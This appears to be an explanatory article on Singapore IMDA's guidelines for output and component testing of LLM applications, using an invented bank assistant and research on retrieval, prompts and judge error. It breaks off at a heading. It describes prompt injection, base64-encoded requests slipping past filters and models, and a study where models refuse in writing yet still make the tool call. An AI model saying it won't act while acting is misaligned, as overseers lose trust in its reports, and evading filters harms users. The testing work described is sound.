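# Output Testing and Component Testing of AI Applications

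## What are output testing and component testing?

Output testing and component testing are two ways to check an application that runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text in response to text. In output testing, the tester sends requests to the complete application and judges its responses. In component testing, the tester checks whether a single part works or whether the parts produced the response in the way the developer intended. Companies usually offer the public a product that combines the model with filters, standing instructions and a document search, and any of these can cause a bad answer.

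Output testing and component testing are central to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital sector. The Starter Kit recommends testing an application's outputs first and then its components.

### One request through a bank's assistant

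Suppose a bank puts a chat assistant on its website. The bank and all figures about it are invented. A customer enters her account number and asks what she would lose by closing a one-year fixed deposit three months early.

Her message first goes through an input filter, which screens requests before the model receives them. The filter deletes the account number and lets the question through. A search program called the retriever then looks for passages that match the question in the bank's knowledge base, a store of documents outside the model that includes the bank's fees and terms. It returns three: the current terms for fixed deposits, last year's terms (which nobody removed) and a page about savings accounts.

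The model now writes an answer using the question, the three passages and the system prompt, which holds the bank's standing instructions to answer only from the passages, give no investment advice and not reveal these instructions. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) because the model generates its answer from what the retriever found. An output filter then screens the answer for content such as personal identifiers or harmful material, and the customer reads what is left. IMDA notes that in applications that can also act, for instance by moving money between accounts, this filter may check whether an action is safe and valid before the application carries it out.

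Suppose the customer reads that she will lose half her interest, when under the current terms she will lose all of it. The retriever may have ranked last year's terms above this year's. The model may have received the right passage but given an answer that contradicted it. Or the input filter may have deleted the words "three months" along with the account number. The customer sees the same wrong answer in every case, but the bank needs a different fix for each.

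### Testing the whole

IMDA defines output testing as treating the application as a black box and checking whether its overall behaviour meets expectations. The tester uses only requests and responses. At the bank, that could mean sending the assistant a few hundred customer questions and comparing its replies with answers written by the bank's staff. IMDA places output testing after the developers have put all components and safeguards in place, so that the tester uses the same application that customers will use.

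Output test results can also show which kinds of queries an application handles badly. In IMDA's example, a chatbot may do well on financial queries but badly on medical ones. Similarly, the bank's assistant might handle deposits well but mortgages badly. The bank would then know to investigate mortgage queries, but not yet what to fix. After a fix, the tester can run the output tests again to see whether the application now reaches the required level.

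Testers mostly get their evidence in two ways. A benchmark is a fixed exam: a set of prompts, a measure of quality, and an evaluator that grades the responses. Red teaming is a live search for weaknesses, in which the tester adapts to what the application does. The red teamer may be hostile, posing as a branch manager who urgently needs a customer's balance, or may simply ask the muddled questions that real customers ask. (Security specialists also use the term for attacks on a company's whole computer system. IMDA restricts it to the content that the application produces.)

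A few lines of code can grade multiple-choice answers. Free text is harder to grade, so testers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades responses against written criteria. The judge can grade thousands of answers, but its grades may change from one run to the next, and it may favour answers because they are long. IMDA therefore wants human experts to check a sample of the judge's grades.

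These tests also differ from ordinary software testing because an LLM can respond differently to the same request. IMDA therefore advises testers to repeat at least part of the test and to vary the wording of the prompts, including by adding spelling mistakes.

The application's score must then meet a threshold before its owner judges it fit for release. IMDA compares this threshold to a passing mark and leaves each organisation to set its own, because a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry desk.

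### Testing the parts

Component testing means testing the parts inside an application. IMDA recommends using it to find where the application failed when outputs are poor, and to verify that the application produced correct outputs through the intended steps.

Isolation testing resembles unit testing, in which programmers check one piece of code by itself. The tester takes a component out of the application and runs it separately. For example, a tester might run a bank's input filter without the model or the retriever, feed it 100 messages that contain account numbers, and find that it removes the number from 96 of them.

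The second form is the ablation test, in which the tester removes or disables one component, runs the whole application again and measures what changes. Suppose the bank's tester holds 500 conversations with the complete assistant and finds an account number in 2 of the replies. With the input filter switched off, the count rises to 3. The filter looks close to useless in this test, even though it looked valuable in the isolation test.

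Both results can be right, because the output filter also removes account numbers and catches nearly everything that gets through when the input filter is removed. IMDA points out that ablation may reveal such interactions, which a test of the filter alone cannot show. But IMDA describes removing one component at a time, which makes any component with a good backup seem unimportant. The bank would therefore be unwise to delete its input filter because removing it caused only one extra leak in 500.

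### Three steps and five risks

The guidelines divide testing into three steps. An organisation first identifies the risks that matter for its application, decides how much to test for them, and sets its thresholds. It then tests the application, starting with outputs and moving to components. Finally, it analyses the results, determines whether the application met the thresholds, and decides what to fix or do next.

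An application that meets its thresholds has achieved what IMDA calls "baseline safety and reliability". This baseline is not a common standard, so two banks could both claim it after setting quite different thresholds. A reader of either claim also needs to know the thresholds used.

IMDA names five risks, and for each of them it lists both output tests and the components to examine.

| Risk | Output tests | Components to test |
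|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Accuracy and grounding on questions within the application's domain; suitable handling of questions outside it | Retrieval-augmented generation |
| Bias in decision making | Parity testing, which compares results across groups; perturbation testing, which changes selected attributes of a case and compares the results | Model, system prompt, input filters |
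| Undesirable content | Which types appear and how often; how easily a user can elicit them; helpfulness | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | Which types of sensitive data leak and how often; how easily a user can elicit them; helpfulness | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Resistance to direct and to indirect prompt injection | Input and output filters, system prompt |

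Grounding is how well the information supplied to the model supports its answer. Helpfulness appears under two risks because an assistant could avoid leaks by refusing every question, but it would then be useless to a bank. A prompt injection is direct when the user types the attack into the chat, and indirect when the attacker hides instructions in material that the application will read, such as a web page or an uploaded file.

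The right-hand column is a summary, and IMDA's detailed chapters are narrower. In those chapters, the component testing section on data leakage is about the system prompt, and the one on adversarial prompts is about input filters.

IMDA lists public benchmarks for three of the risks in the table, though some are still in development. It lists none for bias or data leakage, because both depend heavily on the decisions an application makes and the data it can reach. For example, only the bank can write a test for leaks from its own customer records.

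A public benchmark may measure something narrower than its name suggests. The AI Verify Foundation works with IMDA on AI testing, and its *Starter Kit Cookbooks* document the tests available in Moonshot, the foundation's open-source testing toolkit. One of these tests, on specialised financial advice, has 25 prompts, fewer than the 30 to 50 that IMDA suggests as a minimum for a narrow topic. An LLM judge grades only whether the application avoids giving financial advice without a disclaimer, so the bank's assistant could get full marks and still misstate the penalty on a fixed deposit. To catch such errors, the bank needs its own questions, with answers from its own terms.

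### How strict is the order?

IMDA writes that component testing examines an application's inner workings "particularly when output results are not up to expectations". Under Version 1.0, component testing is therefore a priority when outputs fall short, but it is not limited to those cases.

IMDA says component testing remains useful even when output results look satisfactory, because a correct output can mask a fault. Its example is an application that gives the right answer even though its retriever found irrelevant documents. Suppose the retriever in the bank's assistant returns only the page about savings accounts, but the model still states the correct penalty because the figure was in its training data. The assistant passes the output test. When the bank later changes the penalty, the retriever still returns the wrong page and the assistant keeps quoting the old figure.

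An organisation that follows IMDA's guidelines tests outputs first. Component tests are most urgent when the outputs fall short, but IMDA also considers them useful for an application that passes, especially where the stakes are high. It does not require them for an application to pass.

IMDA's guidelines went through a public draft, which grew out of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a programme of tests on real applications. An announcement that PR Newswire (2025) carried on 29 May 2025 called the pilot's insights the "blueprint" for the draft. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) records that participants asked for movement towards industry standards on what to test and how, and presents the draft as an initial step.

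According to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), the draft was titled *Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications*, and IMDA took comments on it until 25 June. FutureCIO's *IMDA unveils world's first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications* (2025) reported that the draft covered four risks and started with seven baseline tests. More than 60 companies sent feedback. Version 1.0, released in January 2026, added "reliability" to the title and bias in decision making as a fifth risk.

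None of these accounts mentions a stricter order. Neither does the summary of the draft in AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, which describes it as a step-by-step guide to thinking about risks and testing for them. The slides for AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a programme that followed the pilot, present the draft as a way for developers to "validate overall safety of app" and also give no order for output and component tests. This is weak evidence, because a short summary or a slide would probably omit such a detail anyway. The draft itself may have set a stricter order.

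### Status and scope

The guidelines are voluntary. Even companies that joined the sandbox did not have to follow them in their tests. AI Verify Foundation called the draft a starting point and asked participants only to explain which parts they found irrelevant. But IMDA describes version 1.0 as a first step towards codifying standards for AI testing.

The guidelines apply to applications that perform text-based tasks, such as answering questions, summarising documents or drafting marketing copy. IMDA says that agents (systems that plan and act over several steps) and systems that handle images or sound are among the developments that raise new concerns, and it intends to expand the guidelines in stages. It focuses on the period between the end of development and release, but insists that monitoring after release remains essential.

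The bank tests outputs before components only when it is deciding whether the complete application is safe and reliable enough to release. IMDA states that its tests complement standard performance testing, including unit, integration and system testing, and do not replace it. The engineers who built the bank's retriever should therefore have tested it long before anyone asked the finished assistant a customer's question.

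## Why test the whole application first?

A bank about to release an AI assistant has four reasons to test the whole assistant before its parts. Customers see only the assistant's output, the parts affect one another, the results show where further work is worthwhile, and the bank often cannot inspect a model it rents from a supplier. These reasons are not equally strong, and most of the evidence concerns how the parts affect one another.

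### What customers meet

If the output filter stops a harmful answer, the customer never sees it. An answer can also be acceptable in general but wrong for a particular application. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a refund chatbot. If a customer writes to it about self-harm, the company may want it to decline the subject because of liability, even if the model would have replied safely and kindly. Testing the model alone could not reveal this failure, because the rule comes from the company.

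The paper comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Goh and colleagues advise developers to expose the entire application through a single API (a connection that lets other programs send it requests) and to test it as a black box, which is how users experience it.

GovTech tested two chatbots this way shortly before their public release. The team assembled 1,600 basic adversarial prompts, then applied templates for known attacks to them to make 33,600 harder ones. Although the two chatbots' replies differed notably, a single LLM judge could recognise refusals from both. According to Goh and colleagues, the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to address them before release.

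They give no scores for either chatbot and do not compare their findings with what component tests would have found. The pilot is good evidence that a team can test whole applications in bulk before release, but poor evidence that this should come before testing the parts. If the bank tested the assistant's parts first and then the whole assistant, its customers would be just as well protected. To justify starting with outputs, one has to show that good results from the parts can mislead.

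### A thousand harmful requests

In this made-up example, the bank collects 1,000 harmful requests, such as questions about how to launder money, and tests each component separately. The input filter misses 100 requests. The model, tested without filters on all 1,000, gives harmful answers to 50. The output filter then receives those 50 answers and misses 10.

An engineer might multiply the three rates (10% × 5% × 20% = 0.1%) and predict that 1 harmful response in 1,000 will reach a user.

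Now suppose that 40 of the 50 harmful answers come from requests that the input filter missed, and that the 10 answers the output filter missed are all among those 40. Then 10 harmful answers reach users, ten times as many as predicted.

| Step | Rate in separate tests | Rate among requests that get that far |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter misses the request | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
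| Model answers harmfully | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Output filter misses the answer | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Harmful responses that reach users | 1 predicted | 10 actual |

The engineer's multiplication was wrong because the requests that got past the input filter were not a fair sample of all the requests. Let F mean that the input filter misses a request, M that the model answers it harmfully, and O that the output filter misses the answer. The bank needs the probability that all three happen, which is P(F) × P(M given F) × P(O given F and M). The engineer used P(M), the model's rate of harmful answers over all 1,000 requests, instead of P(M given F), its rate over the 100 that got past the input filter.

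Several safeguards could easily fail against the same attack. Goh and colleagues describe requests in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, as one of the harder attacks. Such a request might get past a filter that looks for suspicious words, and past safety training that the model received mostly in ordinary language. If the model also replies in base64, the output filter may be unable to read the answer, in which case the encoding would have defeated all three safeguards.

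Clustering can also help the bank. If the input filter catches all 50 requests that the model would answer harmfully, nothing harmful reaches a user. The same three component rates can therefore produce any result from 0 to 10.

Component testing could also find the ten failures, but only if each component behaves the same inside the application as it did alone. The bank would record what each component did with each of the 1,000 requests, match the records by request, and count the failures without running the complete assistant. This would avoid the mistake of multiplying averages.

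### Safety as a property of the system

Nancy Leveson, a systems-safety engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because safety depends on how the components interact.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows why component tests are not sufficient. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a false touchdown signal. When the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement set off the touchdown sensors, and the software shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. On this account, nothing had broken; the sensors gave a signal that engineers knew they might give, and the software responded as it would to a real touchdown.

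Reliable components are not necessary either, because other parts can make up for a bad one. In the constructed example, a model that answers 50 harmful requests in 1,000 is not reliable, but customers are still safe from those answers if the two filters together stop all 50.

*Modular Certification* (2002), a report on aircraft software that John Rushby of SRI International wrote for NASA, describes a way to certify systems by parts. The maker of a component states what it guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. The people who build a new aircraft then check that the aircraft meets those assumptions, even when something fails. If it does, the existing evidence about the component applies to the new aircraft too.

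This is a good answer, but somebody still has to check the connections. A language model's supplier would also have to specify the system prompts, documents and tools with which its guarantee holds. A supplier might truthfully promise that its model refuses nearly all harmful questions when it receives only the question, but that promise would not cover any application that uses retrieval, because retrieval adds documents to the model's input.

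Leveson's argument also complicates output testing, because if safety belongs to the whole system, the bank has to decide what that system includes. Goh and colleagues note that an application with a poor score may still be fit for release, because a login requirement or a well-designed screen can make attacks less likely. A tester who sends prompts through an API bypasses the screen, and perhaps the login too, so what the bank tests as the whole application is only part of the service its customers use.

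### What retrieval does to a model

Researchers have tested directly whether a model stays as safe inside an application as it was alone. Much of their work is on retrieval, where the model bases its answers on documents that somebody has chosen. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs that a retriever picked for each question. A separate model judged the answers.

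Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval than without it. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and 9.2% with retrieval. The number of risk categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from 7 of 16 to all 16.

Harmful documents explain little of this. An and colleagues found that 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer to the question, and Llama-3-8B still answered 7.9% of the questions unsafely when its documents were safe. One document described how police use GPS trackers to follow vehicles, and a model turned it into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In other cases the model added harmful details from its own memory, despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not prepare a model for summarising sources, but they did not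 test this.

A bank that had tested this model and checked its documents separately would have found each safe and missed that they were unsafe together.

The effect varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% when its documents were safe. Gemma-7B seemed unaffected because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. Retrieval also sometimes blocked attacks. Most of the adversarial prompts that had worked against Llama-3-8B alone failed when An and colleagues tried them with retrieval switched on. A bank that tested only the bare model would miss some dangers and spend time on others that its customers could never trigger in that form.

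A newer study, *RAG-Safety-Bench*, qualifies these findings. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) removed the retriever and chose the documents themselves so they could change one thing at a time. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents.

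All five models gave harmful answers most often when the documents included the answer. Even Phi-4-14B, the safest model, answered 41.0% of the harmful questions correctly with these documents, compared with 10.4% without documents. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4-14B gave them slightly more often, and Qwen-2.5-7B clearly more often. The models were safest when given random documents, partly because they replied that they could not find the information.

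Safe documents therefore seem to make some models unsafe but not others. The two studies used different questions, documents and judges, and mostly different models, so it is hard to say why An and colleagues found the problem in so many more models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also ran their test only once. Even so, in both studies, safety without retrieval did not guarantee safety with it. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe when it had documents on the topic, whether or not those documents contained the answer.

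A better retriever does not solve the problem either. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that tuning raised a retriever's success at finding the right documents from 16.8% to 49.7%, but the model's safety still suffered. Testing the retriever alone would have shown a large improvement and missed the harm to safety.

Even the way a document reaches the model can affect its answers. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight models the same web pages by different routes and had a judge rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.47 when the researchers pasted the page into the prompt, 2.66 when the model fetched it with a tool while handling the harmful request, and 2.44 when the model fetched it before receiving the harmful request.

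These differences are small, and one of the eight models, Granite-3.1-8B, showed almost none. But the model and the page were the same each time, so testing them separately could not have revealed the difference. Nawal and colleagues report similar patterns in several closed frontier models. This matters because the other retrieval studies mostly used small or old models.

### System prompts, long documents and tools

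The effect of a system prompt depends on the model that reads it. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested three safety prompts on eight small models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions and collecting 20 answers to each question. One early Mistral model complied with 65% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt, 20% with the official prompt for Meta's Llama 2 models, and 55% with a shortened version of that prompt.

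On another model, Orca 2, the shortened prompt worked almost as well as the full one. It cut compliance from 54% to 3%, compared with 2% for the full prompt. Testing the short prompt only on Orca 2 would not have revealed the problem with Mistral. Safety prompts also had a drawback. Llama 2's own prompt raised the model's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

These models are old, and the questions were synthetic. The more recent *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that adding a safety instruction improved safety in all three models tested, but its effect on harmless requests varied by model. The improvement in safety may now be easier to predict than the effect on harmless requests.

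Goh and colleagues also cite *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that the length of a system prompt can compromise safety, although the experiment was about long documents. Lu and colleagues gave 16 models 1,543 risky instructions, with and without accompanying text that averaged 5,424 words. GPT-4o responded safely to 73.7% of the instructions alone and to 40.4% with the text. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 74.2% to 13.4%.

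The scoring probably exaggerates the drop. In the version with text, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and passed only if both answers were safe. In the short version, it answered the instruction alone. But the models' ranking also changed, which a stricter pass mark alone would not obviously cause. Llama-3.1-8B ranked second among the eight open models on short instructions and seventh on long ones.

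Tools add a further difficulty because an application can cause harm through its actions even when its text is harmless. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes a test with 2,304 prompts in which models refused unsafe requests in writing but still made the tool call. In some cases this happened with 66% of the requests the model had refused in ordinary chat. An assistant that says it won't move a customer's money but then moves it would pass a chat test of the model. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), much of the change in refusal appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

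### Evidence on the other side

Not every study finds that applications change models much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models in their February 2026 versions, including Claude Opus 4.6, and scored 60,112 responses. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that organises how a model works on a task). Two of the scaffolds lowered measured safety by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, compared with 0.5% for the choice of scaffold.

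The third scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a task among several calls to the model and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points because, when it split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the model was answering a different question. The fault was in what one layer passed to the next, and neither layer looked broken on its own. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says such faults are common in practice but gives no figure.

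Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear). The retrieval studies tested harmful requests, so his small average changes do not contradict their results. His averages also combine large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold made Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. The bank will run one model in one configuration, so it can learn little from an average over six models. Gringras concludes that safety requires testing each configuration.

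The bank has no good grounds for assuming that its assistant and the model inside it are equally safe, and this is the best reason not to decide on release from component results alone. It should not assume that the assistant will be less safe, either.

### Where to spend the effort

Output tests can save work because they show which failures get past all the safeguards. In the constructed example, a bank that tested only the parts might start by improving the output filter, whose miss rate of 20% is the highest of the three. Suppose a test of the whole assistant shows that eight of the ten harmful responses came from requests in base64. A small program that decodes such requests before they reach the input filter might prevent most of the eight, and the bank could improve the output filter later.

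Testing outputs first does not always save effort. In an output test, every prompt passes through the retriever, the model and the filters, and a judge then grades the response. GovTech's two sets together contain 35,200 prompts. An engineer can test an input filter on that many messages without calling the main model, so if the filter is plainly broken, it makes no sense to run the output test first. Starting with outputs is efficient when the parts have already passed their ordinary engineering tests, as IMDA expects. But it directs effort only to failures that show up in the outputs, and a test of ordinary size can miss rare failures.

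### When the model belongs to someone else

The bank probably rents its model and cannot see the model's parameters or training data, so an output test suits its situation. Ma and colleagues observe that even in testing research, people typically treat the model as a black box.

But a bank can also test the model in isolation without access to its internals. It can send harmful requests straight to the supplier's API, with no system prompt, documents or filters. Gringras notes that the safety results in developers' own reports on their models come from direct calls of this kind. Lack of access to the model's internals is therefore a weak reason to test outputs first.

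A supplier's rules can obstruct both kinds of test. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their study because the harmful questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service. If the bank put the same questions to its own assistant, those that passed the input filter would reach the same supplier, so the bank may need permission first.

The lack of access does limit how the bank can fix problems. It cannot retrain a rented model that turns out to be unsafe with its documents, but it can change the system prompt, the filters, the documents or the supplier. The studies of retrieval and prompts suggest that it will then have to run the whole assistant again to find out whether the change worked.

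### Are the results too specific to use again?

A critic could accept all this and still object that testing a single application is a poor use of effort. Testing a model alone produces a result that anyone considering the model can use. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tested eleven models with no filters and no system prompt in order to attribute the behaviour to the models themselves. The bank's result applies only to one assistant with one set of documents, so another bank can't use it.

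To decide on release, though, the bank needs to know whether this particular assistant is fit for its customers. A more general result would not be enough to establish that.

Comparing applications is harder but possible. A tester can send two applications the same prompts through the same kind of API and have the same judge grade both, roughly as GovTech did with its chatbots. IMDA recommends suitable public benchmarks partly because they give similar applications a common point of reference. The comparison is fair only where the applications should behave alike. Goh and colleagues would not apply a test about medical advice to a chatbot that teaches biology, because answering medical questions is part of that chatbot's job.

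The judge also has to be the same, because two banks with different judges could easily report different scores for equally safe assistants. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement between three automated safety judges on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. One pair scored 0.66, but the other two scored only 0.47 and 0.48.

Scores for bare models apply less well to other settings than the critic supposes. Gringras found that just switching questions from multiple choice to free answers, with grading to match, changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. He also estimated the reliability of a single overall safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.879. He advises against using such a score to decide whether to deploy a model.

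Published results for models tested alone are still useful. In the study by An and colleagues, the models that were safest alone were mostly also the safest with retrieval. A bank could sensibly use published results to pick three models to try, and then test its assistant with each.

The critic is right that the score no longer applies once the bank replaces the model or adds a large set of documents, but the bank can reuse the prompts, grading criteria and API to test the new version. GovTech drew the same lesson from its pilot and is building a testing platform called Litmus, so that teams across the agency can run centrally maintained tests on their own applications.

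## How much can an output test establish?

An output test can show that an application seldom fails on requests like those in the test, but not that it never fails. An application with no failures in a test of the size that IMDA suggests could still have a failure rate of several per cent. The meaning of the result also depends on the pass mark, the judge's mistakes and how the tester chose the prompts.

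### Setting the pass mark

IMDA tells organisations to set their thresholds before they test. A manager who already knows that the assistant scored 93% can easily argue that 92% is good enough.

For some failures the threshold is zero, which IMDA calls a hard gate. Its examples include terrorist content, child sexual exploitation material and advice on self-harm. An application that passes a hard gate has produced no such content in response to the benchmark's prompts. IMDA accepts that the application might still produce it in rare cases that the benchmark leaves out.

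If the bank has no obvious absolute figure to use as a standard, it can compare the assistant with the staff who used to answer the questions, similar products, the assistant's previous version or the underlying model. Even matching the underlying model's safety can be difficult, because adding retrieval can make a model less safe.

GovTech's Litmus platform has a default threshold of 95% safe responses on 1,600 prompts, so an application can give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. IMDA defends this tolerance by arguing that most users are benign and no application can resist every inventive attack. But developers have to investigate any response that gives harmful specialised advice or could mislead citizens, whatever the overall score.

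IMDA gives a similar warning about high scores in general, noting that an application with 99% accuracy may pass even if the remaining 1% of its answers are critical or highly dangerous failures. Suppose the bank's assistant gets 10 of 1,000 questions wrong. Its score would be the same whether it gave ten customers the wrong closing time for a branch, which would harm few of them, or told them that they could close a fixed deposit without a penalty, which would be a serious problem for the bank.

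Somebody therefore has to read the failures before the bank accepts the result. The bank may then tighten the threshold, or relax it if the failures do little harm or other safeguards deal with them. IMDA requires evidence and a written record for any such change, and says thresholds "should not be quietly changed to achieve a pass".

This rule is sensible but weak, because the bank records its own reasons for a change and nobody outside the bank has to agree. Anyone who relies on the result should ask for the original threshold as well as the final one.

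### No failures in fifty prompts

Suppose an application fails on a share *p* of requests, and the tester picks *n* requests independently and at random. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the application fails on 1% of requests, a test with 50 requests has only a 39% chance of revealing a failure.

The tester can use the same formula to find how high the failure rate could be before *n* prompts without a failure would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the tester solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and gets *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

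| Prompts | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 1% | 95% upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 1,600 | over 99.99% | 0.19% |

As good practice, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It says there is no "magic number" and recommends more edge cases where the risk is higher. Tests of this size usually find common faults, but they are poor evidence that a fault is rare. After 50 correct answers about early withdrawal, the assistant could still be wrong as often as about one time in 17. To show with 95% confidence that it is wrong less than 1% of the time, the bank would need 299 prompts with no failures.

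A test that finds a few failures also leaves a wide range of plausible failure rates. If the assistant gets 2 of 200 questions wrong, its score is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. A bank with a threshold of 99% could report a pass, but it would have little reason to be sure that the assistant's true accuracy meets the threshold.

Most companies test on roughly this scale. According to AI Verify Foundation, most testers in its pilot used a few hundred test cases, although two used tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands.

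### An error in a footnote

A footnote in IMDA's guidelines underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. It gives roughly 10,000 per risk category as the number needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. But 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of seeing such a failure even once. Reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,100 prompts (ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.9999)), and even 95% takes about 30,000.

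The footnote cites AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, where the claim appears in a guest blog by Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms. He writes that "catching" a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence requires approximately 10,000 prompts per risk category, but shows no calculation. The number may have come from dividing 1 by 0.01%, which gives the number of prompts that produce one failure on average.

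Mohiuddin's conclusion that testers cannot find rare failures by brute force still holds, and the case for it is stronger if they need nine times as many prompts. But somebody could wrongly infer from the footnote that running 10,000 prompts without a failure makes it nearly certain that the failure rate is below 0.01%. An application that fails at exactly that rate would produce no failures in 10,000 prompts 37% of the time.

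### When the judge is wrong

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the tester recognises every failure. In a hypothetical example, an LLM judge grades 10,000 answers, of which 100 are failures. The judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the good answers. It therefore flags 90 failures and 198 good answers, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. The measured failure rate is 2.88%, while the true rate is 1%.

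If *t* is the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, then:

reported rate = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

*t* = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

In the example, (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) recovers the true 1%. Statisticians have used this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for LLM judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates.

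A judge can also make an application look better than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge inflates low accuracy and deflates high accuracy. For the bank's judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true failure rate is about 17%. It reports too many failures below that rate and too few above it. These mistakes also shrink the measured difference between applications. If one assistant fails 1% of the time and another 3%, the judge reports 2.9% and 4.6%, so the second assistant appears to fail 1.6 times as often as the first instead of three times. The same happens when the bank compares its assistant before and after a repair.

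To use the correction, the bank needs to know how often its judge is wrong. It can estimate this from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. The set may contain a higher proportion of failures than real use does, because the formula uses it only for the judge's error rates on passes and on failures. Lee and colleagues suggest first grading about ten answers of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind would reduce the uncertainty most.

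A small calibration set can make the correction nearly useless for an application that rarely fails. Suppose people check 200 good answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged 4, or 2%. The judge's true rate of false alarms could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. The corrected failure rate is 2.7% if that rate is 0.5%, but zero or negative if it is 2.88% or more. The bank therefore still can't tell whether the assistant fails less than 1% of the time. To account for this, Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test.

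*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes less stable as *s* and *f* get closer, because the formula then divides by a smaller number. The correction also assumes that the judge errs equally often everywhere, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own study. In that study, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a calibration set, and the researchers then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. The bank's judge may be reliable on deposits but much worse on mortgages, and a single correction would hide that difference.

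No formula helps if the test never reports a failure of the relevant kind. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, the automatic check that decides whether a version passes reported no failures. By the rule of three, a manager might have concluded that at most about 3% of conversations went wrong, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check caught none of them and raised no false alarms, so *s* and *f* were both zero and the correction became zero divided by zero.

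This was mainly a fault in how the company had connected its tests. The check failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and the LLM judge's quality scores had no effect on the result. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but none of these notes made the check fail. Zhang and colleagues work for the company and studied only its product, so their numbers may not apply elsewhere. But their case shows that a clean result is evidence against only the failures that the test can record, so people should also read at least some of the answers that passed.

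### Repeated runs

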